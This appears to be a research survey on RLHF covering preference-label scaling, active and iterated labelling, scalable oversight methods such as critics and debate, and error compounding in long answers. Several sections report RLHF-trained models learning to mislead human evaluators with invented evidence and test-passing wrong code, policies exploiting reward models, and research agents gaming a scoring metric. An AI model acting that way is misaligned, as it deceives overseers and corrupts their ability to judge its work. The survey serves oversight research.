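How much extra preference labels help varies greatly between datasets. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models with up to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets and tested each model on held-out comparisons from its own dataset. Doubling the data helped most for SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where it raised accuracy by 2.4% to 4.7%. They contrasted earlier work on a summarising task, where each doubling added about 1.1% up to 65,000 labels, with Meta's Llama 2, whose reward models were still gaining accuracy at 2.9 million examples.

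More labels helped less on RewardBench, a broader test covering chat, reasoning and safety. For most datasets and most kinds of question, adding data from the same source did not improve the score and sometimes lowered it. Shen, Sharma and Qin also reported that 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF outperformed 140,000 from HH-RLHF, another dataset of human preferences.

The result shows that a set of labels suited to the task can be as useful as a less suitable set many times larger. It doesn't show that a developer can discard 93% of a dataset if the rest is well chosen, because the 10,000 examples weren't selected from the 140,000. They came from a different dataset, with different prompts and a different collection method.

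The same study found that reward models tolerate many wrong labels. With 30% of the labels reversed, most kept more than 90% of their original accuracy. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that started at 75% accuracy would keep two-thirds of it by guessing. The wrong labels mainly moved the models' predicted probabilities towards 50%. That may matter more when training a language model than in a test of accuracy, because training uses the size of the scores as well as their order.

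Later work has not settled when more labels stop helping. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) pooled almost all the popular public preference datasets and still got a weaker reward model than from its own curated mixture. It concludes that accumulating preference pairs is not enough alone. *CDRRM* (2026) trained a generative reward model that is given written criteria before it judges the answers. Its accuracy rose between 1,000 and 3,000 training examples, then stayed level up to 20,000. Such a model starts with much of the knowledge it needs to judge an answer, and the examples mostly teach it to apply the criteria.

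At a far larger scale, *WorldPM* (2025) describes reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, trained on about 15 million preferences from public forums. More data and larger models steadily improved their ability to detect misleading answers. Larger models also improved markedly on questions with a definite answer, but tests of subjective preference showed no clear improvement with scale. Automatic checks are least able to measure subjective preferences, so this result suggests that a huge stock of labels may not replace careful collection. Training on the forum data first still improved reward models' results after further training on human preference datasets of 7,000 to 800,000 examples.

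### Labelling in rounds

All these studies of dataset size used labels collected before training began. Developers often collect labels in rounds instead, with people comparing answers from the latest policy in each round. Bai and colleagues did this in 2022 because their reward model had been trained on too few high-scoring answers to score them accurately. Meta did the same for Llama 2 in 2023, training successive reward models as new batches of human comparisons arrived. Meta also trained Llama 3 in several stages, according to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

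Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied how well this works over four rounds. They used a small policy of 410 million parameters and simulated the labellers with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts, and the researchers then trained a new reward model and a new policy. They varied three choices:

- **The labels.** The new reward model could learn from the latest round only, from all rounds together, or from a sample of all rounds that stayed the same size.
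- **The reward.** The policy could train against the newest reward model, the average or lowest score of all the reward models so far, or a single model made by averaging their weights.
- **The starting policy.** Each round could begin with the original policy, the policy from the previous round, or a blend.

Pooling all the labels and restarting from the original policy gave the best results. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero beyond a distance of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it remained positive at that distance, even when the reward model learned only from the latest labels. That model had learned from the same number of labels as the first-round model, but its labels were worth more because they covered the kinds of answers that training produces.

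Averaging reward models worked less well than training one on the pooled labels, although the gap was smaller with larger reward models. Continuing from the previous policy was risky because once a policy had learned to exploit its reward model, further training often failed to correct this, even with a better reward model.

The improvements became small after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The experiment used only tiny models and simulated labels, so improvements in other settings are unlikely to shrink at the same point. It also didn't compare four rounds of 1,000 labels with 4,000 labels collected at the start, so we can't tell how many labels the rounds saved.

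Rounds also make the reward model depend on the policy, because the policy's answers become the reward model's next training data. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) examines this loop and proposes a penalty for policy changes that would greatly affect the retrained reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* corrects the existing reward model for changes in the policy's answers instead of collecting new labels. This is cheaper than a new round, but the correction can use only the information in people's earlier choices.

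### Adjusting the models after every batch

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, measured how many labels a developer could save by collecting them during training. At Google DeepMind, they trained a 9-billion-parameter policy in four ways:

1. Collect all the labels on the starting model's answers, then train.
2. Retrain the reward model and the policy from scratch after every 25,600 labels.
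3. Adjust both models after every 64 labels.
4. Do the same, but also estimate how uncertain the reward model is about each answer, and use this to choose which answers to compare.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the fourth method produced a policy as good as the one the first method produced with 200,000. The reduction in labels came from combining fresh answers, frequent updates and a better choice of pairs. It also depended on preventing a collapse that had occurred in earlier versions of continuous training after a certain number of batches. The researchers did this by adding a small positive amount to the training signal that makes an answer more or less likely.

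They projected that a million labels used this way would match a billion collected in advance. But the experiment had only 200,000 training prompts with one comparison each, so the projection extends both curves well beyond the data. A thousandfold reduction in labels also reflects a much smaller difference in quality. In Aouad and colleagues' formula, with p at 0.01, going from a million labels to a billion raises the cap only from 4.5 s to 5.8 s. When returns diminish this steeply, a moderately better method can match an older one with a tiny fraction of the labels.

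The labels in this experiment came from a reward model that Google had based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human choices. The same model also evaluated the finished policies. It was much larger than the policy so that its labels would be complex enough to resemble people's, but real labellers disagree with one another and change their minds in ways it may not reproduce.

### Choosing which pairs to label

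Statisticians have long studied how to choose the most informative experiments on a fixed budget. Liu and colleagues describe preference labelling as the same problem, where each comparison is a small experiment. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a comparison's information about the difference between two scores is P(1 − P), where P is the probability that a person prefers the first answer. For two equally good answers, this is 0.25. If the scores differ by 3, P is about 95%, so the developer could have predicted the choice without paying for a label, and the information is only 0.045.

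*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses this idea to select nearly tied pairs for labelling, and proves a bound on how many labels the method needs. A label helps if a pair is nearly tied because the reward model hasn't learned enough to tell which answer is better. But if people are evenly divided, another label adds little beyond confirming that they are.

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) tries to separate these cases with an ensemble of reward models. For each prompt, the policy writes 20 answers and each reward model picks the best. If the picks are spread over several answers, the prompt goes to the labeller. If the reward models mostly agree, they supply the label. Before choosing a pair of answers, the method discards pairs that the individual reward models rate as close to a coin toss, since people would probably be divided on them too.

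The policy trains on labels from both the labeller and the reward models, but the reward models train only on the labeller's, because training on their own labels would make them more confident in their mistakes. The labeller was again a reward model. With up to 30,000 queries to it, this method produced better policies than three competing methods at both 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, though its advantage over the strongest competitor was slight for the smaller policy.

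Like other ensembles, this one misses any mistake that all its members share, because when they agree, the prompt isn't sent to the labeller. The labels go to the cases where the reward models disagree most, which aren't necessarily the ones that training is most likely to exploit.

Comparing the answers that currently look best is intuitive but can waste labels. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, proved that methods favouring answers that might turn out to be excellent can spend an extremely long time collecting comparisons that do little to settle the score differences that matter most. Li and Yan instead direct labels to the differences most relevant to improving the policy. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) similarly concluded from experiments that choosing the best single answer is not the same as choosing the most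 informative pair. Its actively chosen pairs produced better reward models and policies than pairs chosen by fixed rules, but it leaves collecting labels from people to future work.

A developer can also choose who does the labelling. Liu and colleagues describe methods that select the comparison and the labeller together, so a difficult medical question might go to a doctor and a question of tone to someone cheaper. *RLTHF* (2025) divides the work between a language model and people. The language model labels everything first, a reward model trained on those labels helps find the ones likely to be wrong, and people correct them over several rounds. The paper reports that this matches the quality of fully human labelling with less than half the human work. Most of the labels still come from the language model, so the result depends on the reward model finding the wrong ones.

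## Can a model learn to produce work that its labellers cannot judge?

Labelling even a well-chosen pair of answers is useful only if the labeller can tell which answer is better. Label quality can therefore limit how much a policy improves, even when labels are cheap and plentiful.

### How labellers can train a model that outdoes them

RLHF relies on people finding it easier to judge an answer than to write one. Jan Leike and colleagues stated this assumption in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). The policy writes the answers and labellers only have to recognise improvements, so after enough small improvements the policy may write better than any of the labellers.

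Labellers don't have to be very good judges for a model to improve. Suppose the model writes 10 answers to a prompt and their quality follows a normal distribution. A perfect judge would pick an answer about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. A judge whose opinions correlate with true quality at only 0.5 would still pick one about 0.8 above it. The model can learn from that choice, write 10 better answers and improve again. This works for as long as the correlation stays above zero, but the correlation may change as the answers become more sophisticated.

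Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested the premise on 32 graduates, most of them experienced annotators. Working alone, they answered 66.3% of a set of school mathematics questions correctly. When they compared two other people's worked solutions, they answered 82.5% correctly and took no longer. They also improved on all four of the other tests. But a majority vote among five separate answers to the mathematics questions was almost as accurate, at 81.8%, so some of the benefit probably came from pooling several people's work.

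### Where the premise fails

One mistake can ruin a long program or a proof. A labeller can be much surer that the work is wrong after finding a mistake than that it is right after finding none. Suppose half of a policy's proofs contain an error, and the labeller misses 60% of those errors but never objects to a correct proof. Out of 100 proofs, the labeller approves 80, and 30 of those are wrong. The policy can get the other 20 approved by correcting the error or by moving it somewhere the labeller doesn't look, and it earns the same reward either way.

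Perhaps only a few specialists can follow a proof in research-level mathematics. Other labellers can judge only whether it reads like a good one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) imagined a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. They argued that people could not reliably tell whether the code followed the user's intentions or was safe to run.

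People miss faults in much shorter programs too. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to review short pieces of Python code containing bugs that other contractors had inserted. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece, but they caught far fewer bugs than language models did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reviewers making fewer comments, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

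### Random mistakes and shared ones

The harm from labelling mistakes depends on whether labellers make the same ones. Suppose an honest answer deserves a score of 2 and a flattering answer deserves 1.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, labellers who respond only to quality choose the honest answer 62% of the time.

If the labellers then accidentally record 30% of their choices the wrong way round, the honest answer still wins 55% of the labels. If they instead record every choice correctly but give flattery an extra point without noticing, the flattering answer seems to deserve 2.5 and the honest one wins only 38%. The table shows how often a majority of labellers would favour the honest answer.

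| Labels on this pair | 30% reversed by accident | Everyone adds a point for flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 38% |
| 11 | 63% | 20% |
| 101 | 84% | under 1% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | practically 0% |

Accidental mistakes average out as labels accumulate, but when labellers share a bias, more labels make the wrong verdict more certain. A reward model fitted to the biased labels learns to add a point for flattery, and testing it on new labels from the same people would not reveal the error. Training a language model on those scores then amplifies the bias, as it does any other difference in score.

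A shared preference for long answers would work in the same way. Shen, Sharma and Qin successfully trained reward models with 30% of the labels reversed, but shared preferences also make that result less reassuring for developers. New labels can correct a reward model that overrates a strange answer nobody has yet compared with others, but if the labellers overrate the answer too, their labels will confirm the mistake.

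### When training makes answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF leads models to mislead people. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. The question-answering model chose between two answers and argued for its choice.

The researchers trained the model in two separate runs, using a reward model fitted to general chat preferences in one and a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments in the other. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated their evaluators, who usually wrote a few simple tests of their own.

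They then paid 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether the work came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
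| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

People approved of the models' work more often, although the models became hardly any more accurate. In one case, people choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

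After RLHF, the question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, and incorrect ones often passed every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues instead rewarded correctness directly, the models did become more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

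The study does not show that these answers were beyond human judgement, since people with no time limit had worked out the correct answers to the reading questions. But the problem still arose when the reward model for arguments was trained on labels from people who also had no time limit. The results come from small models and hurried evaluators, and more careful checking might have caught more of the mistakes.

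### Can a reward model outdo its labellers?

A large pretrained model has seen a great deal of good and bad code. Flawed labels might be enough to show it which distinction people care about, and it could then draw that distinction more accurately than they do. Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, called this weak-to-strong generalization. They couldn't test it on a superhuman model, so they used a small model to stand in for people and a larger one to stand in for the model that people would supervise. The experiment had three steps:

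1. Train the small model, called the weak supervisor, on correct labels, then have it label new examples.
2. Train the large model, called the student, on the weak supervisor's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the best result the student could be expected to reach.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

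Each term is an accuracy on the same test, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 70%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0.

Students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. With the smallest supervisor, the largest student typically recovered about 25%, but this rose to nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues also rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when those predictions contradicted the labels.

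Students did much worse at reward modelling. On the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, they usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. An extra stage of training on the text of the answers, without the preferences, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Also stopping training at the best moment raised recovery to 30–40%, but finding that moment required the correct labels.

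The students had copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap in ability was large, a student's accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the training data. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, but Burns and colleagues warned that this might not carry over to human supervisors. A small model's mistakes may be hard for a larger one to imitate, whereas a model trained on human writing could become very good at predicting human mistakes. For example, it would probably learn easily that labellers share a liking for flattery.

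The experiment also measured only the reward models' accuracy. Burns and colleagues did not train a policy against them, so the results do not show how robust they would be to overoptimization.

### Weak supervision since 2023

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested whether such gains carry over to other collections of preferences. One 8-billion-parameter student beat its 1.7-billion-parameter teacher by 1.48 percentage points on the safety dataset it had learned from, but by only 0.52 points on another. Le and colleagues then penalised the student for moving its internal representations too far from those of the pretrained model. The penalty gave the best or joint best result in 41 of 60 comparisons with other methods, but one student trained this way scored 2.61 points below its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset.

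Their results also show a weakness in the PGR. One student recovered 1,537.5% of the gap on its own dataset, but its advantage did not transfer to another dataset. A figure that large arises when the ceiling is so close to the supervisor's accuracy that the denominator is nearly zero.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported a much better result from research done by AI agents. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Two human researchers first spent seven days improving existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on chat preferences. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent another five days on the problem and recovered 97%. The agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding.

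One of the methods that Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* estimated how likely the supervisor was to mislabel each example, then combined the supervisor's label with the strong model's own prediction. This recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, accuracy rose by only half a point, which could have been chance. The strong model's predictions about these comparisons were too weak to correct many labels.

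The agents could not see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR each time. Their search for methods therefore relied on feedback from an answer key, which a developer whose labellers can't judge the work won't have. Some agents also found ways to score well without using the supervisor, such as choosing the most common answer to each mathematics problem, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

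The newer work shows that a reward model can sometimes learn far more from weak labels than the 2023 results suggested. People still have to provide the weak labels, and these experiments also required correct labels to determine which methods worked.

### Giving labellers a critic

Another approach is to help labellers make better judgements. In critique-assisted labelling, a language model points out possible mistakes in an answer, and the labeller decides which criticisms are right. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out possible mistakes in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. They then ranked several critiques of each altered program, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model and CriticGPT.

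The inserted bugs made the critiques easier to judge, because contractors knew at least one mistake that a good critique should mention. For naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone. Their critiques contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the model's own, but more than those of contractors working alone.

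McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a labeller had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person who could read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second labellers gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The 24% figure covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem, so the difference may reflect both its ability to find suspect answers and any help its critiques gave in judging them.

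The experiment did not test whether better critiques produce a better policy, because OpenAI considered that too expensive. It used short pieces of code and no multi-file projects. The critic could make labels worse if it introduced a new bias that all labellers then shared. People still inserted the bugs, ranked the critiques and rejected false criticisms.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging a system they knew was usually right, and concludes that giving them meaningful help is not straightforward. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers, so the labeller hears objections to both. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides on scientific and technological topics that few participants knew well.

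People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily have been due to chance. The starting figures were low partly because the researchers arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic. Even after a debate, people did only moderately better than guessing between two answers, though groups using weighted votes reached 65.3%.

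One debater always argued for the truth, which a developer could not guarantee in practice. The debaters also had no training against these judges. Carro and colleagues cite other work from 2026 in which debate training improved mathematical accuracy but the debaters learned to exploit a model acting as judge.

Debate may also help least where labellers are most mistaken. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate improved accuracy on COVID-19 claims by 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7% for sceptics.

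### Recursive reward modelling

A critic's comments may also become too difficult for people to check. In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling as a way to extend human judgement in stages. People first train an agent on a task where they can judge the work unaided. That agent then helps them judge work on a harder task, on which they train another agent, and so on. For example, people might train one assistant to write software tests and another to explain what a function does, then use both to help judge a model that builds whole applications.

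Wen, Lou and colleagues tested a related idea with chains of critiques. People first answered difficult school mathematics questions and English reading questions alone. They then compared two answers written by Qwen2.5 models, wrote a critique and gave their own verdict. Next, they also saw two critiques written by the models, and finally two model-written critiques of those critiques.

| What people had to work with | Maths, 7B model | Maths, 72B model | English, 7B model |
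|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 43.8% | 43.8% | 34.4% |
| Two model answers | 53.1% | 68.8% | 59.4% |
| Two critiques as well | 56.3% | 70.3% | 67.2% |
| Two critiques of critiques as well | 54.7% | 65.6% | 64.1% |

People who compared two of the larger model's mathematics answers reached 68.8% accuracy, while the model alone scored 63.3%. This is direct evidence that people can sometimes correct a model that is better than they are at the task. Most of the benefit came from seeing the model's answers, and accuracy fell slightly at the last stage in all three tests. The drops are only a few percentage points and may be due to chance, but the results don't show that adding stages keeps helping. The questions were also multiple-choice with known answers, which makes them much easier to judge than the quality of a long report.

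Recursive reward modelling still depends on human labels. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes the initial agent as learning purely from human feedback. At every later stage, people still have to decide whether to trust their AI assistants. If an early assistant always misses the same kind of security flaw, the labels it helps to produce will teach the next agent that code with that flaw is acceptable.

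*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls it "a very open question" whether the whole process would produce a system that does what people want. McAleese and colleagues saw their critic as only the first step in such a process and did not know when another step would be appropriate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes 2025 experiments on four kinds of oversight, including debate, in which oversight became less likely to succeed as the supervised system grew stronger.

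Burns and colleagues had tried a simpler chain, without human judges, in which each model labelled data for a slightly larger one. Several small steps worked better than one large step on chess puzzles but made no difference on reward modelling.

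## Do errors compound from step to step, and must people label them?

People can often judge a single line of algebra even when they can't judge the whole proof. But a long answer may have thousands of lines, and one bad line can make the whole answer wrong. If mistakes build up faster than a model can correct them, people might have to find and label them step by step, which would take far more work than comparing finished answers.

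### The argument that long answers are doomed

The best-known version of this worry comes from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, considers autoregressive language models, which write one token at a time and build on whatever they have already written. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

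P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e is 0.01, the chance of success halves about every 69 tokens, falling to 37% after 100 tokens and about 0.004% after 1,000. The slides call the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

LeCun had made the same argument in 2023, in posts reproduced on a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always go wrong"). He added that RLHF may lower e but leaves the model "subject to exponential divergence". On this view, labels that halve e let a model write answers twice as long with the same chance of success, but no number of labels removes the limit. LeCun wanted systems that plan by searching for actions that meet an objective, rather than more labelling. He was still calling autoregressive models "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

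The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about whether it describes real models. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind the argument: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

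The formula also doesn't give a value for e. A model that gets 90% of its 10,000-token answers right would have an e of about 1 in 95,000, and by the formula its success rate wouldn't fall to half until its answers reached about 66,000 tokens. So even if all three assumptions held, the argument would set no practical limit on answer length until somebody measured e.

Errors are unlikely to be equally common at every position. In the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", a model is far more likely to get the last word wrong than the first. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend heavily on distant context, and that these "key" tokens carry most of the risk. They replace LeCun's formula with

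P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where k is the number of key tokens, and e_key and e_non are the error rates for key tokens and for all others. If 90 tokens in 1,000 are key, with a 1% error rate, and the rest are always right, the whole answer is correct about 40% of the time.

That is a large improvement on 0.004%, but the chance of success still decays exponentially. If 9% of tokens are key in answers of any length, it halves about every 770 tokens instead of every 69. The decay is slower than exponential only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the answer. Arbuzov and colleagues think it does, because even a book-length argument may depend on a limited number of decisions. They present this as a hypothesis supported by other people's results and have not fitted the formula to data.

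### What happens if a model can recover

The assumption that matters most is that no error can be repaired. Suppose instead that a model is either on track or off track. At each step, it goes off track with probability e if it was on track, and gets back on track with probability r if it was off. If p(t) is the chance of being on track after t steps, then

p(t + 1) = p(t)·(1 − e) + (1 − p(t))·r

The chance levels off at r/(e + r), when departures and recoveries balance. With e at 0.01 and r at 0.1, that is about 91%.

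| Steps | No recovery | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 90.9% | 93.7% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 56.6% | 90.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 50.0% | 90.9% |

A language model that takes ten steps on average to recover from a mistake is therefore about as likely to be on track after 1,000 steps as after 100. Miranda proposes the same two-state model for systems that work with an automatic checker, such as a proof checker that rejects an invalid step so that the language model can try another. Miranda offers this as a hypothesis to test and reports no measurements.

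A model can finish on track even if it made mistakes along the way. With these numbers, a run of 1,000 steps contains about nine mistakes on average, and the chance of a run with none is still 0.004%. This may not matter for a mathematical answer, since the model can cross out a bad line and continue. But an agent that has emailed the wrong customer can't unsend the email when it later notices the mistake.

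If even a few mistakes are irreversible, the chance of success again decays exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose one mistake in 20 is irreversible and the model recovers from the others as before. It then has about a 63% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an irreversible mistake, and about a 1% chance of getting through 10,000. Success in a long task therefore depends mainly on the rate of irreversible mistakes, which may be much lower than the total rate.

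### Why copying an expert can go wrong

The idea that errors compound is older than language models and comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert. For example, recordings of a good driver show thousands of examples of driving in the middle of the lane and hardly any of returning from the edge. A small steering error puts a car trained on these recordings in a position they rarely cover, where it is more likely to make another error.

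Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose the learner makes a mistake 1% of the time in situations the expert would reach, and after one mistake gets everything else wrong. Over 20 steps, it makes about 2 mistakes on average, compared with 0.2 if it recovered immediately. Over 40 steps, it makes about 7. In the worst case, the total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, because a longer task gives the learner more chances to make a first mistake and more steps to get wrong afterwards.

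In 2011, they and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). The learner drives, and the expert records what they would have done in each situation the learner reached. The developer adds those labels to the training data, retrains the learner and repeats. The total error then grows only in proportion to the length of the task, provided the expert could recover from a single mistake with limited further error. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, the total error can again grow with the square of the task's length.

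This argument for continued labelling has firmer theory behind it than any other. A pretrained language model learns by copying, and the forum participant complained that chess books never show a writer recovering from the kind of mistake a language model makes. DAgger supplies those missing examples, and it needs new labels whenever the learner starts reaching new situations. Developers do something similar when they collect preference labels in rounds.

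But the theory doesn't require the expert to be a person. A stronger model or a planning program could supply the labels. Reinforcement learning also trains a policy on the situations that the policy itself reaches, but it needs only a reliable reward there, not an expert to demonstrate the right action. The learner needs feedback on its own mistakes, and human labels are one source of it.

Later theory has also narrowed the gap between copying and DAgger. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied copying with the logarithmic loss that language models use in pretraining. They proved that the number of expert examples needed need not grow with the length of the task, if the total reward for a task stays within a fixed range and the class of policies doesn't become more complex as tasks get longer. A single network that handles every step can meet the second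 condition. Longer examples also contain more steps to learn from, so the error per step can fall as the task grows. They also found that, without further assumptions, asking the expert about the learner's own situations doesn't guarantee any improvement. It can still help in some cases, such as when a car has drifted to the edge of the lane.

### Models that continue their own mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether language models behave like the car. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. At every turn, the researchers named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. If "apple" was 12 and "chair" was −5, the correct replies to "apple" and then "chair" were 12 and 7. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so nearly all failures came from carrying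 out the steps.

All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, a version of Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on, which a constant error rate cannot explain.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier replies were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier replies were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect. The more wrong replies they inserted, the more mistakes even these models made. They call this effect self-conditioning. The models are trained to predict likely text, and after many mistakes, another mistake is more likely.

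Imitation-learning theory predicts this failure, and making the models larger didn't fix it. But the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason in writing before each reply. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier reply was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct results instead of likely continuations, or that the models may have been less exposed to their earlier mistakes because the conversation did not keep their earlier reasoning. Removing old turns also helped models that don't reason in writing, though this works only when a model needs nothing but the latest total.

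Asking a model to check its work was less effective. Some Gemma models improved at first, then ran out of room because the checks were so long. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. A model may need training, rather than just an instruction, to correct itself well.

Reasoning also let models do far more in a single reply. Without it, even very large models could not reliably add more than about six numbers. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, each with at least 80% accuracy. If the error rate were constant and errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean roughly one fatal error in 9,800 additions. These are 2025 models, and adding numbers is much simpler than most work. Sinha and colleagues judged that between 20% and 48% of recorded failures in three more realistic agent tests resembled self-conditioning.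 However, they classified the failures by hand, and it is often unclear which step of such a task was wrong.

### Does success fall faster than the formula predicts?

If mistakes make further mistakes more likely, we might expect models to succeed at long tasks even less often than (1 − e)^n suggests. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) claim in *Beyond pass@1* that this happens. They ran ten openly available models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, repeating each task three times with each of two agent set-ups. The study covers 23,392 attempts.

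Khanal and colleagues assume that a medium task has about twice as many steps as a short one and a long task about four times as many. A model that completes 80% of short tasks should then complete 64% of medium ones (0.8²) and 41% of long ones (0.8⁴). They cite two models that did worse than predicted. Qwen3 30B completed 22.2% of long tasks against a prediction of 33.0%, and Mistral Nemo completed 12.1% of medium tasks against a prediction of 28.6%.

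The published results across all ten models don't support the claim. The predictions in this table come from applying the same rule to each model separately and averaging the results. Those for very long tasks use the same rule, with an assumed eight times as many steps.

| Task length for a person | Tasks completed | Predicted by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Short (up to 5 minutes) | 76.3% | – |
| Medium (5 to 30 minutes) | 59.8% | 62% |
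| Long (30 minutes to 2 hours) | 50.5% | 46% |
| Very long (2 hours or more) | 52.1% | 29% |

Applying the rule directly to the 76.3% average would lower the prediction for long tasks further, to 34%. Eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than the rule predicted, although six did worse on medium ones. Overall, success fell quickly at first and then levelled off.

Khanal and colleagues attribute the supposed extra decline to agents' tendency to persist in their errors. That could explain why agents fail to recover, but it cannot lower success below the formula's prediction, because the formula already assumes that any error makes the task fail. Success would fall below the prediction only if the error rate rose before the first mistake or if the longer tasks contained harder steps.

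The levelling off is weak evidence of recovery too, because the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight actions from an agent, while software tasks that take a person about as long need 15 to 25. With partial credit, the average score for software fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, while the score for document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The study also ran the Qwen3 models with their written reasoning turned off, so it doesn't show how much reasoning would have helped.

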